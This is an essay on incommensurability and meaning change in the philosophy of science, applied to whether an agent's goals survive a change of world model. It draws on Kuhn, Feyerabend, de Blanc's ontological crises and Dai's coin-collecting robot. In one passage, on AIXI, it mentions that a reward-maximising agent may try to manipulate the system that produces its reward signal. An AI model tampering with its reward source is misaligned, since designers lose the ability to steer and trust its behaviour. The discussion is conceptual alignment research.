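# Incommensurability, meaning change and Kuhn loss: whether goals survive a change of world model

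## Goals written in the terms of a world model that is later replaced

In the philosophy of science, two theories are incommensurable when at least some terms of one have no exact equivalent in the other. The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and the Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend both introduced this use of the word in 1962. They were writing about how scientists change their beliefs about what exists. But people and machines also have goals, which they usually describe in the terms of whatever theory they hold at the time. A physician who believed in the four humours wanted to restore their balance in a patient. Once the physician stops believing in humours, it is not obvious what happens to that goal. Researchers who study artificial agents have encountered the same problem.

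### The coin-collecting robot

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, described a robot designed to find spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the house consists of everyday objects with properties such as shape and colour. These objects obey something like high-school physics, and the people and pets among them follow a rudimentary psychology. The designers wrote the robot's goal as a rule that scores how good each state of this modelled house is, which was enough for the job. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The rule works only on a list of objects with shapes and colours, so when it receives particles instead, the program throws an error and crashes.

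Nothing in the house has changed, and any coins under the sofa are still there. The robot fails because two of its parts, which the designers built to work together, no longer do. One is the world model, or ontology, which is the set of things, kinds and laws an agent uses to describe and predict the world. The other is the utility function, which assigns each possible state of a world model a number for how good it is. If O₀ is the set of states in the old model, the utility function is U: O₀ → ℝ, a function from those states to the real numbers. A state x of the new model O₁ is not in O₀, so U(x) is undefined. If U(x) were zero, the robot could at least conclude that it was doing badly, but without a value it has no grounds for preferring one plan to another.

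Dai took the name for this situation, ontological crisis, from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc wrote that when an agent replaces its ontology, its original goal "may not be well-defined" in the new one, and the agent must resolve this before it can plan. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them. The robot's designers might hope to repair it by telling it which particles make up a coin, but this case is harder because it is unclear what in the new model would correspond to an atom. De Blanc proposed a way to compute a map from new states to old ones, but called the method ad hoc.

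*Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, applies the term to any agent, "human or not". Its clear example is a believer who loses faith in God and finds old motivations obsolete or even nonsensical. Dai did not think this was an ontological crisis, or at least not a severe one, because a world model that contains gods, oneself, other people and inert matter changes little when the number of gods is set to zero. Moving from either version to a model of microscopic particles is a far larger change, and Dai doubted that people have ever restated their values in those terms. They keep the everyday model, in which a person has a certain amount of pain, and use physics when they need a better prediction.

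Dai asks how much of the model changed, while the wiki's contributors ask how much of the goal depended on the part that changed. If a believer's every aim was to do God's will, removing God from the model deletes only one item but affects all of those aims.

### Normal science, crisis and revolution

The idea that a change of theory can do more than correct a few beliefs is famous mainly because of Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). On Kuhn's account, most scientists spend nearly all their time on normal science, which is research based on past achievements that their community accepts as a foundation. Such an achievement, which Kuhn called a paradigm, supplies puzzles and much of what is needed to solve them. Puzzles that resist solution are anomalies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists ignore anomalies or explain them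 away if they can, and a single one rarely troubles them.

When enough serious anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in their paradigm and the field enters a crisis. They produce competing versions of the theory, argue about fundamentals and turn to philosophy. If they accept a rival, the result is a revolution, in which an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one in whole or in part. Kuhn's main examples are the changes associated with Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein.

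Kuhn's scientists are in crisis before they have a new theory, because they have lost confidence in the old one. De Blanc uses "crisis" for a problem that arises after an agent has accepted a new model, when its goal is still defined in terms of the old one.

Much new knowledge causes no upheaval. Kuhn remarked that discovering life in some little-known part of the galaxy would contradict nothing in existing paradigms, whereas discovering it on the moon would. He also observed that the same discovery can be routine for some scientists and revolutionary for others. Astronomers could accept X-rays as an addition to knowledge, but for Kelvin, Crookes and Roentgen, who worked on radiation theory or with cathode ray tubes, X-rays violated a paradigm. The same is probably true of goals. Two agents may adopt the same new model and only one have a problem with its goal, because only that goal uses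 terms that the new model changes or drops.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea of incommensurability to Euclid's *Elements*. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. Suppose one did fit m times into the side and n times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that m and n have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem n² = 2m², so n is even. Write n = 2k. Then m² = 2k², so m is also even, which contradicts m and n having no common factor. The two lengths can still be compared without a common unit, since the diagonal is longer than the side.

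Kuhn and Feyerabend borrowed the word "incommensurable" from mathematics, replacing the common unit of length with a common vocabulary. Twenty years later, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (Kuhn, 1983) described what the two had shared. Both had argued that the meanings of scientific terms, such as "force" and "mass" or "element" and "compound", often change with the theory, and that when they do, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Since this doesn't require every term to change, a revolution may leave many terms as they were, and a goal that uses only those terms would survive. Kuhn also insisted repeatedly that incommensurable theories can be compared, as the side and the diagonal of a square can.

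### Incommensurable values and ordinary mistakes

Moral philosophers use "incommensurable" for a different problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) begins by separating the two uses. Values such as liberty and equality are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. Some philosophers reserve the word for a more drastic case, in which neither of two options is better and the two are not equally good.

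The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, should make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. The legal scholar Allan McCay applied this problem to AI in a 2025 article, *Apples and Oranges*. Legal work often means trading justice against efficiency, and McCay asks how anyone could align an agent with human values if it must choose between outcomes it cannot compare on a shared scale.

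Raz's chooser can describe both careers in a single vocabulary and lacks only a ranking of them, and could hesitate for years without revising any belief about what law or music is. The coin-collecting robot had no incommensurable values, because its utility function put every state of the house on one scale, but it still crashed. Since either problem can arise without the other, solving McCay's would not solve de Blanc's. One agent can still have both problems. For example, someone who finds two ways to restate an old goal in new terms may also find no scale on which to rank them.

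Ordinary factual error is a third case, and by far the most common. Suppose the robot, before the prank, expects a coin under the rug and finds a bottle cap. It corrects its belief, the utility function returns a number for the corrected state, and the search goes on. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a model, from uncertainty about which model is correct. He suggests removing this distinction by giving the agent one large model from the start, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would then never have to replace its model, but it would still need some principle for extending the goal to states that its designers never considered.

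Kuhn drew a similar distinction with an example from astronomy. Some of Copernicus's contemporaries called him mad for holding that the earth moves. Kuhn argued that they were not "just wrong", because a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth". A sailor with a false figure for the earth's circumference needs only a better figure, but Copernicus's critics needed different concepts of earth and of motion before they could see his claim as anything but absurd. Some will reply that the critics were talking about the same planet as everyone else and had a false belief about it. Much of the disagreement over incommensurability, and over its effect on goals, is about whether that reply is right.

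### The argument against carrying a goal over

If one puts Kuhn's claim about meaning beside de Blanc's claim about goals, an argument emerges that neither of them stated in this form:

1. An agent states its goal in the terms of its theory.
2. What those terms mean depends on the theory.
3. The successor theory has no terms with the same meaning.
4. A goal carries over only if one can state it in the new terms with the same meaning.

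So the goal does not carry over intact.

Premise 1 depends partly on how the agent is designed. De Blanc assumes that programmers define goals over the states of a model, but they could instead define them over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, always tries to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this alternative unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, produced by a system that the agent may try to manipulate. The premise fits human beings less closely, since it is doubtful that people have utility functions, though they do have aims and put them into words.

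Premise 2 is the thesis of Kuhn and Feyerabend, who held that the terms of a theory get their meanings from the theory's principles and from one another. For example, Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the earth at the centre, classed the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicans did the reverse. Anyone who thinks a word means whatever it refers to in the world, regardless of what its users believe about it, will reject the premise.

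Premise 3 claims more than this and does not follow from it. A word can change its meaning without harm if the new theory can define the old meaning. "Coin" is not a basic term of particle physics, but an engineer might hope to specify which arrangements of particles are coins. If that can be done, premise 3 is false of coins, and the robot crashed because it lacked a definition that somebody could have written. Pain looks harder to define this way. Dai points out that people use physics without having to decide which patterns of particle movement constitute pain. Kuhn claimed only that some terms resist definition, so one has to check premise 3 separately for each goal.

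Premise 4 is a claim about what makes a goal the same goal, so no history of science could establish it. It sets a high standard for sameness. The robot's owner would presumably be content if the same metal discs ended up in the same jar, whatever the robot now took them to be. But with a lower standard, an agent could replace its goal with a similar, convenient one and call the two the same.

Even if all four premises hold, they exclude only one outcome, the one in which the goal carries over intact: the agent finds a single faithful restatement and goes on as before. A goal might instead carry over only after a choice. Several definitions of "coin" in terms of particles could agree about every coin the robot has ever collected and disagree about a half-melted one. The old utility function has no entry for half-melted coins, so someone has to decide. (Read strictly, premise 4 would exclude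 this outcome too, since a goal that needs a decision no longer has quite the same meaning. The conclusion is worded more cautiously to leave it open.)

A goal might also lapse in part. If the robot's designers had asked it to collect coins and keep the cat contented, the first half might have a counterpart in the new model and the second half none. Or the goal might lapse wholly and no longer specify anything definite. A lapsed goal differs from a frustrated one, such as the goal of collecting coins in a house that has none, which is still definite but cannot be reached. Dai was open to the possibility that human values have no principled translation into the terms of physics. The robot's crash is not evidence for any one of these outcomes over the others, because the robot had no procedure for finding out which applied.

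## How terms change meaning when one theory replaces another

The argument against carrying a goal over to a new theory requires the premise that a term's meaning depends on the theory it occurs in. Feyerabend and Kuhn both defended that premise, but for different reasons, and they disagreed about how much of a vocabulary a new theory affects. Which of them is right determines whether an agent with a goal has to re-examine a few of its words or all of them.

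### Impetus, temperature and mass

In the 1950s many philosophers of science thought that a successful old theory remains true as a part of its successor. Ernest Nagel held that scientists reduce one theory to another by deducing the laws of the first from the second, and that the old terms keep their meanings. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), argued that neither claim fits the important cases.

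He began with Galileo's law that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration at height h is GM/(R+h)², where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the earth's mass and radius, so it decreases as h grows. Over ten metres the change is about three parts in a million. Nobody in Galileo's day could have measured this change, but because of it the law that can be deduced from Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's, even though the two are very close.

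In that example only the numbers disagree. Feyerabend's next case is more interesting because the numbers agree and the concepts do not. Medieval natural philosophers wanted to know why a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand. Some answered that the hand gives the stone an inner force, called impetus, which pushes it along until air resistance and the stone's own weight use it up. In empty space nothing would use it up, so the stone would continue at constant speed, just as Newton's first law implies. Feyerabend's argument that one still cannot deduce the impetus theory from Newton's goes like this:

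1. The meaning of "impetus" depends on the laws in which people use the word. One of them is Aristotle's principle that nothing moves unless something acts on it.
2. Newton's theory contradicts that principle, since a body in uniform motion needs no force to keep it going.
3. So no Newtonian quantity is impetus. Momentum, mv, has the right size, but it is a result of the motion and not its cause. A force acting on the stone would be the right kind of thing, but at constant velocity the acceleration is zero, and F = ma then makes the force zero.
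4. Nor can a Newtonian connect the two theories with a law such as "impetus equals momentum", because that law implies that impetus exists.
5. Without a definition or a connecting law, nobody can deduce statements about impetus from statements that do not mention it.

Feyerabend called such concepts incommensurable. He wrote that, from the standpoint of the new theory, the old concept has "zero magnitude, or zero denotation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1965 he had extended this claim to all of the old theory's concepts, so that under the new theory none of them applies to anything.

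A quantity that is always zero affects a goal differently from a term that denotes nothing. Suppose a gunner wants to give each cannonball as much impetus as possible, and then learns Newtonian mechanics. If impetus has zero magnitude everywhere, every plan scores zero and the gunner is indifferent between them. If "impetus" denotes nothing, the gunner has no scores to compare, like the coin-collecting robot. In practice the gunner would probably switch to momentum, which has the same numerical value and has the effect on a wall that impetus was supposed to have. That would be sensible, but it depends on why the gunner wanted impetus, and can't be deduced from Newton's laws.

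Feyerabend's example of temperature is closer to current physics. Classical thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures using an ideal reversible engine that absorbs heat Q₁ at the higher temperature and releases heat Q₂ at the lower one: T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. The ratio must be the same whatever substance the engine contains. Feyerabend stated, without giving the proof, that these two conditions imply the strict second law of thermodynamics, which has no exceptions. In the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, small amounts of heat fluctuate back and forth between bodies, so the strict law is false. Therefore no quantity in the kinetic theory is exactly what the older physicists meant by "temperature". Nagel had already conceded that redefining the word as mean kinetic energy gives it a new meaning, and he took this as a sign that physicists had not yet reduced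 thermodynamics to the kinetic theory. Feyerabend agreed that the meaning was new but thought such changes were a normal and desirable part of the growth of knowledge.

De Blanc's agent had the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. If Feyerabend is right, no region has ever strictly had a temperature in the thermodynamic sense. How much trouble this causes the agent depends on the size of the region. In a simple gas of N molecules whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature, the mean kinetic energy per molecule typically differs from its long-run average by a fraction of about √(2/(3N)). A litre of air contains roughly 2 × 10²² molecules, so the fraction is less than one part in a hundred billion, and the agent can carry on as before. With a hundred molecules the fraction is about 8 per cent, and the agent has to decide whether it wants a steady mean energy from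 moment to moment, a steady long-run average, or only steady surroundings. On Feyerabend's view the old concept applies to neither gas, but only the smaller one creates a problem for the goal, so his "zero denotation" is a poor guide to whether a goal survives.

Feyerabend pointed out that new theories also change what instrument readings mean, so tying the goal to an instrument may not make it safer. Galileo's thermoscope, an early thermometer, was at first supposed to measure a property of the heated body alone. Later investigators recognised that atmospheric pressure and the expansion of the instrument also affect the reading. Someone whose goal was to hold the thermoscope at a certain mark could still do so after the discovery, but this would not keep the room equally warm in all weathers. Feyerabend thought that human observers' reports of what they see are like instrument readings,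 and that their meaning also depends on the theory used to interpret them.

His account of mass concerns two theories that physicists still use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, in classical mechanics an object has one absolute mass, whereas in relativity it has a rest mass and also a relative mass, which depends on how fast the object is moving relative to the observer. Someone who wants to keep a spacecraft's mass below ten tonnes must therefore say which mass, although at ordinary speeds the two are so close that nobody would notice the omission. (Which of them Newtonians had been referring to all along is a separate and much disputed question.)

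Feyerabend thought that an incommensurable rival could be the best test of an established theory, though readers often took him to mean that incommensurable theories cannot be compared. His example was Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. The particles gain energy of motion from the heat of the fluid in a way that the strict second law of thermodynamics rules out. No experiment could show this directly, because it would have required following a particle's exact path and measuring minute transfers of heat. Einstein instead used the rival kinetic theory to calculate the statistics of the motion, and Jean Perrin's measurements confirmed them. Without the kinetic theory, physicists could not have recognised this familiar phenomenon as evidence against the old theory.

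### Kuhn's lexicon

Kuhn came to the subject as a graduate student in the 1940s, when he found passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. He could not believe that Aristotle had written nonsense, and the passages made sense once he realised that the Greek word usually translated as "motion" covered growth, alteration and decay as well as change of place.

In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurability" broadly, for differences in problems and standards, in concepts, and in how scientists perceive the world. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how he later narrowed it to a failure of translation between small groups of interdefined terms. Kuhn said he had only ever meant that some of the words two theories share differ somewhat in meaning. Sankey remarks that this was "far from obvious" in the original book, which is fair because Kuhn had written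 there of scientists working in different worlds.

The later theory is about how people learn words for kinds of things. Kuhn argued that people learn many of these words in sets. For example, nobody has mastered "liquid" without also mastering "solid" and "gas". People have to learn other terms together through laws, as students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" by applying Newton's laws to examples. Patton argues in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* that this kind of training is central to Kuhn's explanation of incommensurability. A community's lexicon is the structure of kind terms that its members come to share through this learning.

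Kuhn's main condition on a lexicon was the no-overlap principle, under which two kind terms may share members only if one kind contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" may overlap because all dogs are mammals, but no dog is a cat and no gold ring is a silver ring. The rule is needed because people who use a kind term expect its members to behave in certain ways. If something belonged to two kinds and neither contained the other, it would be subject to two sets of laws, and people would have conflicting expectations about it. Two theories are taxonomically incommensurable when they sort the same things into kinds that overlap in this way, so adding the old kinds to the new lexicon would break the rule.

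### Keeping every planet under observation

Ptolemaic astronomers used "planet" to mean a body that moves against the background of fixed stars, while Copernicans used it to mean a body that orbits the sun. Suppose an observatory has a standing goal of observing every planet, and its astronomers convert from Ptolemy to Copernicus.

| Body | Planet for Ptolemy? | Planet for Copernicus? | Effect on the goal |
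|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | yes | yes | stay in scope |
| Sun | yes | no | leaves |
| Moon | yes | no | leaves |
| Earth | no | yes | enters |

Discovering a new planet also changes the scope of the goal, but it doesn't require a change in what "planet" means. Uranus, which William Herschel found in 1781, moves against the fixed stars and orbits the sun, so it would have been a planet on either definition. The sun left the list because the definition changed, although no one had discovered or lost an object.

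The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds "planet" share five members, but neither contains the other, because the sun and moon belong only to the Ptolemaic kind and the earth only to the Copernican one. The no-overlap principle rules out this kind of partial overlap. Kuhn concluded that a Copernican cannot keep the Ptolemaic kind as a supplement to the new one. A Ptolemaic astronomer also cannot state the new theory in the old vocabulary, where "planets orbit the sun" is incoherent because the sun is one of the planets and would have to orbit itself.

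If the observatory simply follows the new meaning of "planet", its astronomers must stop tracking the sun and moon, which they need for predicting eclipses, and start observing the earth. They would surely prefer to keep watching the same seven bodies. A Copernican can still specify these by listing them, or by describing them as "bodies that, seen from the earth, move against the fixed stars", which picks out all seven without using Ptolemy's theory.

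Kuhn could reply that this phrase does not name a kind in the Copernican lexicon, because the sun, the moon and Mars no longer share a distinctive law. But the objects of a goal need not obey a common law. People can want to look after their children, their roses and a particular car. The no-overlap principle restricts the terms in which scientists state laws and form expectations, and an agent whose goal uses an old kind term can often keep a description that covers the same objects after the new theory drops the kind.

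A new discovery may leave it unclear what a goal covers. In 1610 Galileo saw four moons circling Jupiter. They were not on the old list of planets, but they move against the fixed stars because they travel with Jupiter. Observing the bodies on the list and observing whatever moves against the fixed stars had until then amounted to the same goal. The moons separate the two, and the astronomers have to ask what the observing was for. McDowell (2025) argues that, for the later Kuhn, understanding an old vocabulary means recognising the problems its users developed it to solve. That suggests an answer, at least if the observing had a specific purpose. An observatory that kept records to predict eclipses can ignore Jupiter's moons, but one that kept them to give a complete account of the moving sky has to include them.

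Feyerabend saw no incommensurability between Ptolemy and Copernicus, although Kuhn treated them as a model case. Feyerabend restricted incommensurability to universal theories, such as Newtonian mechanics, that apply to everything there is and that scientists can test only by first deriving more specific laws from them. Planetary astronomy is not universal in this sense. The two also disagreed about how much changes meaning. Kuhn called his version local because a revolution changes a few connected terms, and astronomers from both sides can still compare their predictions of where Mars will be next month. Feyerabend thought that a change of universal theory alters the meaning of every statement one can derive from it, including reports of observations.

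If Kuhn is right, an agent can go through its goal word by word and look for terms that the new theory has reclassified. If Feyerabend is right, no goal is safe from a sufficiently general theory, even one stated in household words. He held that everyday language has theories built into it as well, and that people should revise it when better theories come along. The observatory's case favours Kuhn. After the change the astronomers still know how to find Saturn, how to point an instrument at it and what counts as a night's record, and only one word in their instructions needs attention. (Kuhn's own advice about old vocabularies was to learn them as one learns a foreign language, without trying to translate them.)

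### What the low-speed limit secures

Physicists have an obvious objection to all this, which is that Newton's mechanics follows from Einstein's when speeds are low. For a body with rest mass m and speed v, relativity gives the momentum p and kinetic energy K as

p = γmv and K = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. When v is much smaller than c, one can expand γ as 1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ and further terms that are smaller still. Substituting this gives

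p = mv(1 + v²/2c² + …) and K = ½mv²(1 + 3v²/4c² + …).

As v/c approaches zero, the brackets approach 1, leaving Newton's mv and ½mv². For a car at 30 metres per second, the correction to the kinetic energy is less than one part in a hundred trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light, it is about 0.75 per cent. At nine tenths, the relativistic kinetic energy is more than three times the Newtonian value.

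Kuhn discussed this objection at length in *Structure*. Its defenders say that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's and that no theory can conflict with its own special cases, so Einstein refuted only some incautious claims about very high speeds. Kuhn replied that one could rescue any theory, including the phlogiston theory of burning, by restricting it to the phenomena it had already handled well. Scientists who accepted such restrictions could never rely on a theory when studying new phenomena, and research would end.

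Kuhn's second reply is that the equations derived from relativity are not Newton's laws, because their terms have different meanings. Adding the condition that (v/c)² is much less than 1 to the statements of relativity yields equations with the same form as Newton's. The symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass, because the derivation does not change their meaning. Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can be converted into energy. To get Newton's laws, someone would have to reinterpret the symbols, which is not part of the derivation. Kuhn accepted that the argument explains why Newton's laws seemed to work. It justifies a driver in acting as if the universe were Newtonian, much as a similar argument justifies teaching surveyors earth-centred astronomy.

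This is a good reply to anyone who says that Newton's theory, concepts included, follows logically from Einstein's. It is much less worrying for someone with a practical goal. An engineer who wants a crash barrier to withstand any impact below a certain kinetic energy can replace the old formula with the new one and will build the same barrier. Kuhn concedes this in his remark about the driver. For goals like this, which depend on a measurable quantity and involve only slow bodies, the limit guarantees that the old and new versions rank the available plans in the same order, unless two plans are so close that a difference of one part in a hundred trillion would decide between them. The limit does not guarantee that terms keep the same meaning, which is necessary according to the argument against carrying a goal over, but an agent that will never have to act differently has little reason to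 insist on it.

An exact goal can become unachievable when relativity replaces Newtonian physics, even if everything involved moves far slower than light. Suppose a chemist wants the total mass in a closed furnace to stay precisely constant. In Newtonian physics, this happens automatically. In relativity, burning a kilogram of coal and letting the heat escape lowers the mass of the contents by about a third of a microgram. The chemist can still keep the mass constant as far as a normal balance could detect, but can no longer achieve the original goal, taken literally.

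The corrections in these formulas shrink smoothly to zero, but some limits that connect an old theory with its successor, called singular limits, behave differently. For a simple example from optics, suppose two identical laser beams, each of intensity I, travel in opposite directions along the same line. In ray optics their intensities add, giving 2I everywhere. In wave optics the beams interfere, and the intensity is 4I cos²(2πx/λ), where λ is the wavelength and x is the distance from a point where the crests of the two waves meet. Ray optics works well for short wavelengths, but the wave-optics intensity at a fixed point does not approach 2I as λ shrinks. It keeps swinging between 0 and 4I, except at x = 0, where it stays at 4I. Only the average over a distance much longer than a wavelength is 2I.

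When two coherent beams of intensity I overlap on a detector, the goal of keeping the average intensity near 2I carries over from ray optics to wave optics, but the goal of having intensity 2I at every point does not, however short the wavelength. Even when the old theory is a limit of the new one, then, one has to check that the particular quantity in the goal approaches its old value in that limit.

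### Whether a few episodes support a general thesis

Kuhn and his followers repeatedly use the same few examples: planets, phlogiston, and Newtonian and relativistic mass. In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, Mizrahi finds no good argument from these examples to a general claim about scientific change.

A deductive argument for incommensurability would have to show that when a term refers to different things in two theories, the theories are conceptually incompatible. Mizrahi's counterexample is the word "kid", which refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, though nobody thinks this makes the two incompatible. Even the disappearance of a term proves little, since chemists could in principle have added Lavoisier's oxygen to the phlogiston theory. They might have said that a burning metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen, which would have explained why it gets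 heavier.

Mizrahi argues that an inductive argument also fails, because other episodes support the opposite conclusion. The ancient physician Galen thought that blood passes through pores in the wall between the two lower chambers of the heart. In the sixteenth century, the anatomist Vesalius could not find any pores. William Harvey, who argued in the seventeenth century that blood circulates, looked for direct connections between arteries and veins, called anastomoses, but did not find any. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi used a microscope to see them in the lungs of frogs. Mizrahi concludes that investigators kept working on Galen's problems and eventually added one of the old concepts to the new theory. He offers this as evidence that the conclusion depends on which episodes one picks, not as a refutation of Kuhn. If Kuhn's defenders instead claim that only some changes of theory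 involve incommensurability, Mizrahi thinks the thesis can no longer explain or predict anything.

Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, replies that Kuhn applied the thesis only to revolutions, or paradigm shifts, as part of an attempt to explain them rather than as a generalisation from a sample. On this reading, Malpighi solved a puzzle within an existing paradigm. Patton admits that the reply may look ad hoc, and agrees with Mizrahi that Kuhn's later and wider claims about language are unjustified. Another problem is that if a change counts as a paradigm shift only when it alters the concepts, paradigm shifts alter concepts by definition, and we learn nothing about how often they occur.

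Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, argues that Kuhn relied on a priori reasons rather than historical evidence. On this reading, an anomaly should not happen according to the old paradigm but is normal according to the new one, so the two paradigms must conflict and neither can follow from the other. Kindi adds that this conflict is all Kuhn meant by calling such theories incompatible, and that it arises only when people want a single account of the same domain.

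That excludes "kid", because zoology and everyday speech don't compete, and an English speaker can use the word in both senses on the same day. But the a priori argument proves less than Kuhn needs. Two theories that predict different positions for Mars conflict, and neither can be derived from the other. They conflict because their proponents mean the same thing by "Mars" and by its position, so the conflict gives no reason to think that any word has changed its meaning.

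Marcum (2015), in *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?*, proposes that the thesis has support other than argument, and that this support is perhaps more persuasive. Mizrahi (2015), in *A Reply to James Marcum*, takes this other support to be the historian's own psychological experience. Kuhn's struggle with Aristotle would be an example. That struggle is good evidence that old texts are easy to misread, but a passage that baffles a reader for months can still have an exact paraphrase. Bryant (2018), in *Each Kuhn Mutually Incommensurable*, doubts that many philosophers ever regarded incommensurability as an established discovery, but values Mizrahi's work for exposing the dubious assumptions that arguments for it would need.

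Mizrahi seems to be right on the general question. Nobody in this exchange has counted how many changes of theory reclassify things the way Copernicus reclassified the sun, and a few famous cases don't show how common such changes are. A count would help someone designing an agent estimate how often its goals will need attention, but it would be of little use to the observatory, because "planet" is already in the instructions and the astronomers still have to decide how to treat the moons of Jupiter.

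## What an old goal refers to after the theory changes

The observatory's astronomers could keep watching Saturn after they changed what they meant by "planet", because Saturn was still there. Critics of Kuhn and Feyerabend have made a similar point about scientific terms in general, that people can go on talking about the same things while their descriptions of them change. If so, the fourth premise of the argument against carrying a goal over is too strict, because the goal would only need terms in the new theory that refer to the same things, even if their meanings differ.

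### Sense and reference

The philosopher Israel Scheffler made this reply in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967), using a distinction Gottlob Frege drew in the 1890s. An expression's reference is the thing it picks out, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, and someone can understand both without knowing that they both refer to Venus. As Sankey explains in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, Scheffler pointed out that claims can conflict as long as their terms share a reference. If one astronomer says that the morning star has phases like the moon's, and another says that the evening star has none, one of them is wrong about Venus.

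The same seems true of goals. Someone who resolves to photograph the evening star every week, and then learns that it is also the morning star, still has a definite goal and can now pursue it in the morning as well.

Desires differ from statements in that they can depend on how their object is described. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although both descriptions referred to the same woman. After he found out, his old wish still had a definite object, but he no longer wanted it. Sameness of reference can therefore ensure that a goal still has a definite object, which was de Blanc's problem, but it cannot ensure that an agent will still want that object after learning more.

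A more serious weakness is that Scheffler's reply helps only if reference stays the same, and Kuhn and Feyerabend thought that it often changes too. For example, "planet" referred to the sun, among other things, in Ptolemy's astronomy but not in Copernicus's. Sankey answers that partial overlap in reference is enough to compare two theories. That lets a historian compare what Ptolemy and Copernicus said about Mars and leave out the sun, but the observatory still has to decide whether to keep tracking the sun.

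How often reference changes depends on what determines it. On the traditional view, a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. New theories bring new descriptions, so on this view reference would change all the time.

### Pointing at a sample

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered a different account in the 1970s. On their causal theory of reference, someone introduces a term in the presence of a sample and applies it to whatever kind the sample belongs to. Other people learn the term from that person and pass it on. They all refer to the original kind because a chain of use connects them to the first naming, even if everyone in the chain has false beliefs about that kind.

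In *Genes*, Philip Kitcher (1982) imagines a speaker who thinks that tigers are spotted, plant-eating relatives of the dog. This speaker can still refer to tigers by intending to use the word as other people do. Kitcher argues that early geneticists who denied that genes were parts of chromosomes were still talking about parts of chromosomes, because they were following the effects of those parts in their breeding experiments. A breeder of that period who wanted to rid a flock of a harmful gene had a goal that modern geneticists can state and help to achieve.

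Putnam's best-known argument is a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Putnam concluded that their word and ours have different meanings, because the two communities learned the word from different samples.

If the causal theory of reference is right, an agent's goal refers to the same kind of thing before and after its theory changes, and the agent only learns more about that kind. A medieval king who wanted gold wanted the element with atomic number 79, even though his alchemists believed that metals were mixtures of sulphur and mercury. His goal survives the change to modern chemistry, but he may have been less successful than he thought, because any pyrite in his treasury never counted towards it.

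However, a sample belongs to many kinds at once. Kitcher describes a person who points at a tiger and names its kind. The tiger is also a carnivore, a mammal, a vertebrate and a quadruped, so pointing alone does not settle which kind the name refers to. Kitcher answers that it refers to the kind that best fits how the namer is disposed to use the word. The namer would, for example, refuse to apply it to most other mammals and quadrupeds.

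This works only where the speaker has the relevant dispositions. Suppose the coin-collecting robot's owner had held up a penny and said, "Collect these." A penny is a coin, a copper-coloured disc and a metal object. The owner would not call a washer a coin, which rules out some of the broader kinds. But the owner may have no settled inclination about whether to call arcade tokens coins. In that case, no fact about the first naming decides whether the robot should pick them up.

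### Terms that named nothing

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance they called phlogiston. Chemists now say there is no such substance. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, objects that the causal theory may still give the word a referent, because air that had lost its oxygen was present when chemists introduced the word. By the same reasoning, "spirit possession" would refer to psychological disturbance. The causal theory also has trouble with "neutrino" and "quark", which physicists introduced for conjectured particles before any experiment could supply a sample.

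This dispute can determine whether an old goal can still be pursued. A healer, for example, might aim to rid a village of spirit possession. According to the causal theory, "spirit possession" always referred to psychological disturbance, so the healer can pursue the same goal with modern medicine. If a description fixes the reference, the term refers to nothing, and there is nothing to get rid of. Yet neither theory seems to address what the healer most needs to know, which is why they wanted to end possession. They will presumably carry on seeing patients if they wanted to relieve the villagers' distress, but not if they wanted to defeat spirits.

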